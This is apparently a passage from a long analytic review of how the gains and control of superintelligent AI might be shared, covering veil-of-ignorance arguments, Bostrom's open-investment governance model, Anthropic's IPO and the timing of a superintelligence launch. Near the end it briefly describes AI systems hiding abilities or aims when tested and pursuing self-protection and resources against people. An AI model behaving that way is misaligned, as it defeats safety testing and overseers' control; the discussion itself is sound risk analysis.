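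Neuman suggests testing models on invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, and assigning the worse conditions sometimes to one group and sometimes to the other. If a model reasons impartially, its answers should depend on the conditions, not the names. This would be a useful test of consistency, but it can't show which consistent rule is right. Given the differences Deck and colleagues found, a developer who lets a model choose the rules influences the answer by choosing the model.

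### The veil over who will win

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that a partial veil of ignorance already exists outside thought experiments and laboratory studies, because nobody is sure when or where superintelligence will arrive, or who will build it. Most people would also gain less from a second fortune than from the first. They would therefore benefit from agreeing now, as a form of insurance, that whoever wins will share some of the gains.

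Suppose that ten countries have 1 unit of wealth each. One of them will build superintelligence and end up with 100 units, while the others stay at 1. Suppose also that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a country. The table shows how much guaranteed wealth a country would value as highly as its prospects under each agreement. In the middle agreement, the winner divides 10 of its 100 units among the other nine.

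| Country's chance of winning | No agreement | Winner gives away 10% | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 60% | 15.8 | 20.1 | 10.9 |
| 90% | 63.1 | 61.8 | 10.9 |

If all ten countries have the same chance of winning, they all prefer equal shares. A country more than about 52% sure of winning would refuse equal shares, and one more than about 88% sure would refuse even the 10% agreement. Countries therefore have a strong reason to negotiate before a clear leader emerges.

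Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power. Most people would rather be certain of running their own lives than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no say. Sharing wealth would also be cheap if superintelligence brought enormous growth. If the world economy became 50 to 75 times as large as it was in 2017, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. At that point, whether the winners gave anything would matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

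Insurance doesn't help countries that have no chance of winning, since they have nothing to offer the others in return. For these countries, Bostrom and colleagues argue separately that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk if someone built a superintelligence that might kill everyone, so she should share the benefits if it goes well. They argue that she is owed something for the risk itself because nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe.

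The baseline for compensating someone exposed to a risk of catastrophe is the life she would have had without that risk. Suppose this life is worth 1 to her, death is worth 0, and the catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing her. The good outcome must then be worth at least 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, to leave her no worse off on average. But she never agreed to the gamble, and adequate compensation doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to take it on her behalf.

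### The case for continuity

Bostrom and colleagues also want the transition to preserve reasonable continuity with the present. They worry about wealth and power becoming more concentrated, and about a reshuffling in which people's future positions have little to do with their present ones. Some people would object on moral grounds, and others because they expect to lose. An agreement to share the gains also depends on the survival of the courts and governments that would enforce it.

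Protecting people's present positions conflicts with the veil of ignorance, since someone who doesn't know what they own has no reason to protect current owners in particular. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone's wealth were reassigned at random, people who are poor now would gain on average, at the expense of the rich. But someone who wants less inequality would not normally ask for such a lottery, because it leaves the gap between rich and poor as wide as before.

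The argument from enforcement seems the stronger part of their case. A person behind the veil would want institutions that can hold the winner to its promise, whatever their place in society turned out to be. But they would have no reason to want today's rich, including the owners of AI companies, to stay ahead.

### Ideal social alignment

A rule for sharing the gains doesn't settle what an AI should pursue when its choices affect people other than its operator. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. A recommendation system that keeps users on a social network as long as possible may do what its operator wants and still harm society by making politics more polarised.

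They call their benchmark for this broader aim ideal social alignment. They imagine that society can rank every outcome the AI might bring about, and that society itself builds and runs the system. The AI would then weigh the harms and benefits to everyone, so it would not have to avoid every harm to third parties. For example, a system that displaces some workers might still be worth adopting if it creates enough value.

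Society could rank outcomes with a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a single score. Korinek and Balwit mention utilitarian and Rawlsian versions. They also recognise that people won't agree on a complete ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method short of dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a consistent social one while meeting a few mild conditions. Korinek and Balwit say that in practice an AI should respect the choices on which people agree or nearly agree, and that society will need other ways to settle the rest.

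The four achievable options in the opening example (P, Q, the projected status quo and the race) form six pairs, and the three groups agree on only two of them. Nobody prefers the projected status quo to Q or the race to P. If agreement between two of the three groups is enough, which is a much lower standard than Korinek and Balwit have in mind, five pairs are settled. The sixth is P against Q, where the leaders and outsiders disagree and the followers don't mind. Harsanyi and Rawls also disagree about this pair, so the veil can't settle it without a further assumption about risk.

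Amartya Sen has argued that the search for perfectly just institutions in theories like Rawls's can distract people from comparing the options they have. A partial ranking partly avoids this problem because it can rule out the race without identifying the best policy. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruistic developer who fills in the rest of the ranking with their own idea of what society wants could become a dictator.

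### Who counts, and by how much

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, so someone has to decide who "anyone" includes. Bostrom and colleagues think most of the minds that ever exist may be digital, and that some of them may matter morally. Suppose 8 billion humans have a welfare of 5 and 80 billion digital minds have a welfare of 3. A policy would raise the digital minds' welfare to 3.5 but lower the humans' to 2. Average welfare rises from 3.18 to 3.36, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts the policy. Rawls's chooser rejects it because the worst position falls from 3 to 2. If the digital minds feel nothing and don't count, both choosers reject the policy because it only lowers human welfare.

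Digital minds are also easy to copy, and each copy would give its kind more weight in the average. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem for elections. A society could deny digital minds an equal vote, restrict how many anyone may create, or let people buy political influence by making copies. A rule chosen behind the veil would need some similar limit, but that limit can't itself be chosen behind the veil, because it helps determine who is there.

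Harsanyi later excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences when calculating average utility. Otherwise, a group that took enough pleasure in other people's suffering could raise the average by causing it. Cederborg uses a similar restriction to keep fanatics from having heretics punished.

The theories also rely on different comparisons between people. *What is the general Welfare?* explains that Harsanyi's theory requires knowing how large one person's gain is compared with another's loss, while Rawls's only requires knowing who is worse off. Rawls hoped to make the comparison easier by using people's rights, income and opportunities instead of their happiness. But any mistake in the scale used to compare people can change the result under either theory.

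Suppose each of the outsiders' points is worth two and a half of anyone else's. P now gives 9, 5 and 7.5, and Q gives 5, 5 and 12.5. Q has the higher total, 22.5 to 21.5, so Harsanyi's chooser switches from P to Q. The worst position is 5 under both policies. Rawls would break the tie by comparing the next-worst positions, which are 7.5 under P and 5 under Q, so his chooser switches from Q to P.

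Other critics doubt that people should set their identities aside. Neuman summarises an objection associated with the philosopher Charles Mills and others: asking people to forget their race may also mean asking them to forget what racism does. Rawls's parties know general facts about society, so they could take account of racism. But they depend on whoever writes down those facts, and a language model trained mostly on the writing of privileged groups would have the same weakness.

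### Why the winners should agree

Rawls used the veil to test principles and never claimed anyone had signed a contract. Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary contract is no contract at all. The leaders in the example could admit they would have chosen Q behind the veil and still refuse to sign it, because they know they are the leaders and can get 6 points from a race.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from what people would agree to out of self-interest. In this account, everyone who joins an agreement must expect to do better than under their best alternative, and the ideal agreement maximises the product of these gains, as in Nash's solution. This gives the leaders a reason to sign, but it also restores the bargaining power that the veil had taken away, because the 6 points they can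 get from a race become their baseline again.

A defender of the veil can reply that the leaders did nothing to deserve being born in a leading country, and that their 6 points come from a race that ruins everyone else. That is a good moral reason to sign, but it may not move a government that doesn't already care about fairness. In Weidinger and colleagues' second study, where no money was at stake, a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off said they would drop that rule once it no longer suited them.

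A real agreement made early is more promising, because the eventual winner will have committed to sharing. A country with a 60% chance of winning would sign the 10% agreement out of self-interest. Once it has won, though, it would be better off keeping the 10 units. The agreement therefore also has to give the other countries a way to collect them, which they must secure while the eventual winner still needs their consent.

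## Owning and controlling AGI under realistic or ideal institutions

People can secure part of the gains from AI by owning shares in the companies that build it, since courts already enforce shareholders' claims. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) builds on this and proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors anywhere in the world be able to buy shares. The host government would set the safety rules and promise not to seize the business.

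In the fullest version, a single American company would issue several classes of shares, for example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals, could invest up to a limit, such as 20% per country. The host government could still block a product it judged unsafe. A risky project would therefore need the consent of both the company and the government, which Bostrom calls a "dual veto structure".

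Bostrom describes the status quo as "an imperfect and partial approximation" of this model. He would like the status quo to move closer to the model, but he thinks it may matter more to resist changes that lead away from it, such as nationalisation. He holds the view without great conviction, and he intends the model only for the years before full superintelligence.

Much of Bostrom's case rests on property law being old and well tested. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including a foreigner's shares, whereas a later American statute can override even a ratified treaty. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Bostrom acknowledges, however, that the United States has frozen or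 seized foreign assets during security crises, so the constitutional protection may be weakest when AGI is most valuable.

### Other ways to organise it

| Model | Who controls it | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Close to present arrangements | Influence depends on wealth |
| National project | One government | No commercial race inside the country | Leaves out the rest of the world |
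| CERN-style laboratory | Member governments jointly | Fairer between countries | Slow to set up, and hard to keep secrets in |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Governments, with votes in proportion to investment | Members get profits and a formal say | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |
| UN project | All countries | The most inclusive | Powerful countries have little reason to agree |

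CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat was an intergovernmental body that built a satellite network. Neither model would stop anyone from starting a competing project. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat, and Bostrom doubts that an AGI laboratory modeled on CERN could outpace companies unless governments also agreed to ban other projects.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an Intelsat-style version in detail. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight allies that share intelligence with it or supply the chip industry would hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most questions alone. The biggest decisions, including what the AI should pursue, would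 require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Each founder's leaders could also switch off the data centres.

The note calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Forethought compares realistic options, as Bostrom does, but tentatively prefers an international project. A monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments, which competing companies can't easily do. So comparing realistic options doesn't settle which model to choose.

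### The inequality argument

Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to about 1, when one person owns everything. To calculate it, line people up from the smallest owner to the largest and plot the share of the total that each fraction of the line owns. If B is the area under this curve,

G = 1 − 2B.

Americans make up 4.2% of humanity. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

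World wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. No standard database measures share ownership worldwide, but financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth, so Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. The coefficient would also be 0.91 if 9% of humanity owned everything in equal shares. By this measure, opening the project to the world's investors is like widening an equal ownership group from 4.2% of people to between 8% and 10%.

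| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American project, shared equally among Americans | 0.96 |
| Open investment, if it matches world share ownership | 0.90–0.92 |
| Forethought's consortium | about 0.60–0.85 |
| Equal share for everyone | 0 |

The consortium's figures are a rough calculation from its equity shares, on the assumption that every country qualifies and each government passes its stake on equally to its citizens. This is as generous as Bostrom's assumption about the American project. The lower figure applies if the 23% for sale is also spread evenly across the rest of the world, and the higher one if a handful of investors buy it all. By this measure, the consortium is less unequal than open investment in either case.

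Open investment looks slightly fairer than the national project, but terrible compared with an equal share. Even the first comparison depends on how fairness is measured. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger fraction of its stocks. In the American project, no 1% of humanity could own more than about 24% (1 / 4.2). Open investment leaves fewer people out, but it concentrates ownership more at the top, which matters if the main fear is that a few people will control AGI.

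Bostrom answers part of this well. He points out that Americans would not really share control of a national project equally. Only a few congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Bostrom also notes that governments would tax AI profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares. But under the default rules, most of that tax would go to the country where the company is based.

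### Anthropic's public offering

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private, and most people could invest in them only by buying shares in listed companies that held stakes. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to go public. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the company's value at the end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

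This moved the status quo slightly closer to Bostrom's model. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering's final size was 1.127 billion shares. The first day's closing price and valuation imply that the company has about 18 billion shares, so the offering sold only around 6% of it. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* that in October the company was considering reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individuals, which would be little more than 1% of the company.

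Anthropic's IPO opened up control less than ownership. Public shareholders have one vote per share, but Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the vote through a special share. Citing the prospectus, Zinner (2026) adds in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this general vote elects only three of the company's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, in shares that carry no general vote.

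Bostrom's model permits votes and profits to be separated in this way, though he says both should ideally be widely spread. The trust may restrain the founders and investors better than an ordinary board would, but someone in Nigeria who buys a share still has almost no say.

The Gini estimate for open investment also assumes that ownership of AI companies follows the same pattern as share ownership in general, which is unlikely given how much founders and early investors own. If a very small group owned half of a company and the other half followed the world pattern, the coefficient would be about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.955, which would eliminate the advantage over the national project.

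If Anthropic were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about two shares, worth $213 at the first day's closing price. If it were divided only among Americans, each would get about $5,100 in shares.

### "Compared to what?"

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model. He calls this unfortunate but asks, "compared to what?" They would plausibly have even less under a national project or a privately held American company. Charities, religious organisations and national funds could also buy shares for them.

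The economist Harold Demsetz made this kind of reply famous in 1969. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private companies do too little research compared with an ideal economy, which seemed to be a reason for governments to fund more. Demsetz answered that Arrow had shown only that markets fall short of an ideal, and that a real government might do worse. He called comparing existing institutions with perfect ones the "nirvana approach", and proposed comparing them with feasible alternatives instead.

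Demsetz identified three errors behind the habit of judging real institutions against ideal ones. People assume that a market's failure proves government would succeed. They treat unavoidable costs as defects that a better system would remove. They also imagine institutions that would work only if people were different. Someone makes all three errors if they reject open investment because a fair UN project would be better, without asking whether the great powers would join or how the project would guard its secrets.

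However, the same standard applies to Bostrom. He compares a national project with a nearly ideal form of open investment, in which shares are spread among investors around the world. Demsetz's method requires comparing the national project with companies as they exist, including the votes their founders hold.

It also matters who decides what is realistic. Part of the case for open investment is that today's AI companies and their investors would accept it but would resist nationalisation or a UN project. Whether they would accept a proposal helps predict what will happen, but using this as a standard of fairness has the same weakness as using the disagreement point, because people who can block a reform get to remove it from the list of alternatives.

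Some of Bostrom's critics object to the status quo itself. One, who says he turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, complains that the model gives founders and early investors an enormous windfall even though, in his view, they made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on gains above $1 trillion, but rates close to 100% would be incompatible with the model.

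Another critic worries that insiders could use an AI to serve their own political aims at the expense of the public and other shareholders. Bostrom answers that government officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so the objection counts against his model only if companies are worse. He is right about how to choose between models, but whichever one is chosen will still need a way to prevent such abuse.

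Several critics wanted the comparison to include the option of not building AGI, at least for now. Bostrom says his paper addresses only how to govern AGI's development, so even a convincing case that one model is better than the others wouldn't show that anyone should build AGI.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Trying to get as close as possible to an unreachable ideal, as people often recommend, can be a mistake. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy can't satisfy one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, satisfying more of the others may not improve the outcome. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

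Suppose a company has a monopoly on an AI service. Each unit costs $2 to provide, and the company can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars each. Each unit also does $5 of harm to people who don't use the service, and the company doesn't pay for it. The economy departs from the ideal in two ways. Competition would fix the monopoly by pushing the price down to the company's cost, and a $5 tax on each unit would make that cost include the harm.

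| | Units sold | Value to users minus cost of provision | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | $24 | $20 | $4 |
| Competition, no tax | 8 | $32 | $40 | −$8 |
| Monopoly, with tax | 1.5 | $10.88 | $7.50 | $3.38 |
| Competition, with tax | 3 | $19.50 | $15 | $4.50 |

Either reform alone makes things worse, but the two together improve on the starting point. Competition alone doubles the sales of a harmful product, while the tax alone further reduces a monopolist's already low sales.

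Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether one company or several should build AGI, and the table suggests why that question is hard to settle separately from regulation. If AGI is an ordinary technology, competition should bring lower prices and faster progress. If it poses extraordinary risks that no company has to pay for, promoting competition could be the most dangerous reform to make first.

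His model also has several parts, which may not work well on their own. Selling new shares to the public spreads ownership, but it also finances faster development. Anthropic received about $118 billion before fees from its offering and the private sale alongside it, and Zinner reports that it plans to spend some of the money on computing power. If safety rules are weak, the extra speed could do more harm than the wider ownership does good. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that governments avoid this problem by buying only existing shares from other investors, which gives the company no new money.

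Protecting companies from seizure raises a similar problem. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad so that no government could easily take over the whole business. That would reassure foreign shareholders, but it could also make a dangerous system harder for the host government to shut down. Placing data centres abroad is safer once there are good rules and a reliable way to enforce them across borders.

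Lipsey and Lancaster's result means only that moving closer to the ideal doesn't prove that a reform helps, so someone has to work out the reform's effects under existing conditions. None of this shows that partial reforms usually fail.

### Whether a comparison needs an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argued that a description of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between imperfect ones. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Knowing the ideal doesn't give us a ranking either, because options can fall short of it in different ways. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red wine.

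On Sen's approach, we can see that a project with some outside checks is better than one that a single person controls without knowing the perfect way to govern AGI. Ranking open investment against the consortium is harder, because one is closer to existing law and the other spreads ownership more evenly. Sen accepts that some comparisons may remain unsettled.

Defenders of ideal theory reply that a reform should also be judged by what it makes possible later. The philosopher A. John Simmons answered Sen by extending Sen's own mountain metaphor. If the aim is to reach the highest peak, the taller of two lower peaks may be the wrong one to climb, because the path up it may not lead to the highest. Suppose open investment scores 60 out of 100 and has a 5% chance of later giving way to an ideal arrangement that scores 100, while the consortium scores only 50 but has a 40% chance. If each otherwise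 stays as it is, their expected final scores are 62 and 70, so the consortium is better in the long run despite its lower score today.

This is a serious concern about a model that Bostrom recommends only for a transition. Once AGI companies become the most valuable businesses in history, their shareholders will have the means and the motive to keep the arrangement. Bostrom wants to spread shares among powerful people mainly because they will then defend the company's property rights, but they might defend those rights just as strongly against a later government that wanted to share the gains more equally.

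The difficulty is estimating the 5% and the 40%. Gerald Gaus, another philosopher, has argued that we know least about the societies most unlike our own, so we should be wary of giving up a clear improvement nearby for an ideal we can barely describe. Institutions for a world with superintelligence would be very unfamiliar. That seems a better reason to prefer arrangements people can revise than to ignore the ideal altogether. Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, is an interim arrangement that members would have to replace no later than 2045.

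### Could the winners pay, or will they?

Hardly any of these arrangements would be a Pareto improvement on the projected status quo, since some people will lose their jobs to AI whoever owns it. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a weaker test. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up.

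Suppose AI makes shareholders $12 trillion richer and workers $2 trillion poorer. The shareholders could repay the workers in full and still be $10 trillion richer, so the change passes the hypothetical compensation test even if the workers receive nothing. The test is useful for finding changes that increase total wealth, but it is a poor way to judge whether the losers have a complaint.

Tibor Scitovsky discovered another flaw in the tests in 1941. When a change affects which goods an economy produces, both the change and its reversal can pass Kaldor's test. Suppose owners and workers use only software and personal care. AI raises the supply of software from 1 unit to 2, but building data centres draws people away from care, which falls from 2 units to 1. Each group's welfare is √software + √care, so both like to have some of each.

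| | Owners have | Workers have | Welfare (owners, workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 software | 2 care | 1.0, 1.4 |
| With AI | 2 software | 1 care | 1.4, 1.0 |
| With AI, if owners hand over 1 software | 1 software | 1 software, 1 care | 1.0, 2.0 |
| Without AI, if workers hand over 1 care | 1 software, 1 care | 1 care | 2.0, 1.0 |

Whichever state is the baseline, moving to the other one passes the test. If the baseline is the world without AI, adopting AI passes because the owners could then give the workers a unit of software, leaving themselves as well off as before and the workers better off. If the baseline is the world with AI, where the owners keep both units, going back passes because the workers could then give the owners a unit of care, leaving themselves no worse off than with AI and the owners better off.

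Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. In this example, that rules out both adopting AI and abandoning it, so it removes the contradiction but doesn't help us choose between them. Actually paying the compensation also prevents the cycle, because each change is then a Pareto improvement, which leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, and a series of those can't lead back to where it began.

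Actually compensating the losers can also make a policy an improvement on more than one baseline. Policy P failed against the projected status quo because it left the outsiders with 3 points instead of 4. If the leaders could transfer 1.5 of their 9 points to the outsiders, with no points lost in the transfer, the three groups would have 7.5, 5 and 4.5. Every group would then be better off than in either the projected status quo or the race.

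If superintelligence brought enormous growth, payment would cost the winners very little, but Bostrom warns that this growth may never happen and that generous people may behave differently after such large changes. The prospect of payment may also not reassure people who fear being left out enough for them to give up racing or sabotage. Kaldor's test requires only that payment be possible, but the people waiting for it need a tax, treaty or shareholding that they can enforce.

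Even equal ownership would not necessarily compensate people who lose income to AI. A translator who loses $20,000 a year because of AI would get little help from $213 worth of Anthropic shares, although ownership would be perfectly equal by Bostrom's measure. Payments to people who lose work, funded by a tax on AI profits, could restore the translator's income without making ownership more equal.

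## Building superintelligence now, later or never

Bostrom's plan for open investment assumes that someone will build AGI, but some of his critics wanted to compare the plan with not building AGI at all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes that comparison and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He denies that going without superintelligence is a "risk-free baseline". About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and an AI that shared our aims might cure most of what kills them.

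Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a heart patient, who could die at once in surgery but can expect to live only a few months without it. The analogies differ mainly in their baseline, because someone who declines to play roulette can expect a long life.

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for this paper, judging outcomes only by how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

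### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

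(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life in each period. Launching now is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

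If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

The 97% figure weights a year of life a thousand years from now the same as next year. If people discount future years at 3% annually, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

The figure also treats death as the worst possible result. Some critics think a badly aligned AI, or one that serves only a few powerful people, could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the undiscounted limit would be 49%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment.

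### Launching now or later

Passing this test doesn't show that anyone should launch now, because humanity could also wait until the technology is safer. Suppose that ten more years of safety research would bring the risk down to 10%. If people meanwhile die at a steady rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 78% of those alive today would live to see the launch. Their expected years, counted from today, are

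40 × (1 − e^(−10/40)) + e^(−10/40) × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 990.

The first term counts the years people live during the wait, and the second counts what they can expect from the launch.

| Choice | Expected years if success brings 1,400 | Expected years if success brings 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 | 40 |
| Launch now at 50% risk | 700 | 30 |
| Launch now at 20% risk | 1,120 | 48 |
| Wait ten years, then launch at 10% risk | 990 | 51 |

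With 1,400 years at stake, launching now at 50% risk looks far better than never launching, but waiting would add another 290 years. Launching now beats this wait only if the present risk is below 29%. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 29% because the comparison now includes a better alternative, even though people value their lives just as much as before.

The model probably makes waiting look worse than it is. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year matches the average of 40 years left, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million a year, since most people alive today will die decades from now. At Bostrom's rate, about 8% of today's population would die during a ten-year wait, rather than the model's 22%. The wait would then yield about 1,170 expected years of life, slightly more than launching now at 20% risk.

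### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth annually, waiting one more year lowers it by 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years. Waiting also brings a 1-in-40 chance of dying before a launch that offers 700 expected years, a loss of about 18 years, so it is clearly better to wait. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year gains only 14 years and loses about 32.

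The gain and the cost balance when the risk reaches

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, expressed as a continuous rate (0.105 for 10% a year). Here p* is 18.6%. From a starting point of 50%, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

The size of the benefit from a successful launch no longer has much effect on p*. If success made people immortal, p* would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A larger benefit makes it more valuable to live until the launch, but it also makes a safe launch more valuable, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

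The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| Assumption | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
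| People dislike gambling with their lives | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

For the last row, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics and raises the total value of a person's remaining life to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling that value and dying at once, because half of 2^0.74 is about 0.84, which is less than 1. Even so, if the starting risk is 50% or 80%, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone will die is still about 21%.

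The best wait is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the safety work is done by then.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. If life after launch is no better than life now, a higher rate lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries. If life after launch is twice as good, a higher rate shortens the wait because impatient people want the better life sooner. In that case, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

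### A pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a working AGI, then slow as they run out of easier problems. In his illustrative scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and at 25% a year for the following year, so it nearly halves in 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the rate he uses for the period before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

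He sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it widely. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in ten years. If the present risk is 20% or 50% and developers could reach AGI immediately, the best plan is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The next table applies these rates of progress to a starting risk of 50%, without discounting or changes in the quality of life.

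| Plan | Risk at launch | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 50% | 700 |
| AGI now, then a pause of 1.3 years | 26% | 1,002 |
| AGI in ten years, no pause | 30% | 773 |
| AGI in ten years, then a pause of 1.3 years | 16% | 900 |

Hurrying is the best plan if the pause happens and the worst if it doesn't. This is the problem of the second best again, since following half the advice can be worse than ignoring all of it. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose that lead, so the pause would probably need an agreement that doesn't yet exist. The plan also assumes the burst of safety progress, and there is much less reason to hurry without it.

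Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. He supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, which averages 50%, and that a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. If researchers ran one test immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

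Tests may not work this well because, as Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, an AI that knows it is being tested can hide its abilities or aims. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at hiding them, they might pass as often as the safe ones, and researchers would learn very little from a pass.

### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster from advanced AI as almost certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that countries should ban such AI worldwide. According to Bostrom, the ban would also cover research on better algorithms and the computing infrastructure that supports advanced AI.

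Häggström, a mathematician who shares many of their worries, sets out the general argument. Machines far better than humans at the skills that matter for taking over the world are possible and may be built soon. Unless developers align such a machine with human values, it may pursue quite different goals. Almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

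If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, Bostrom's arithmetic supports them. A 99% risk is above the 97% limit, so never launching is better than launching now, unless life after a successful launch would be about three times as good as life today. How long to wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk:

| Yearly fall in risk, starting from 99% | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with 3% discounting |
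|---|---|---|
| None | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 825 years |
| 1% | 36 years | 97 years |
| 10% | 16 years | 18 years |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how high the risk is and how fast it can fall. Less of it is about whether superintelligence should ever be built than the book's title suggests. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their position amounts to waiting until a condition is met, with no set date.

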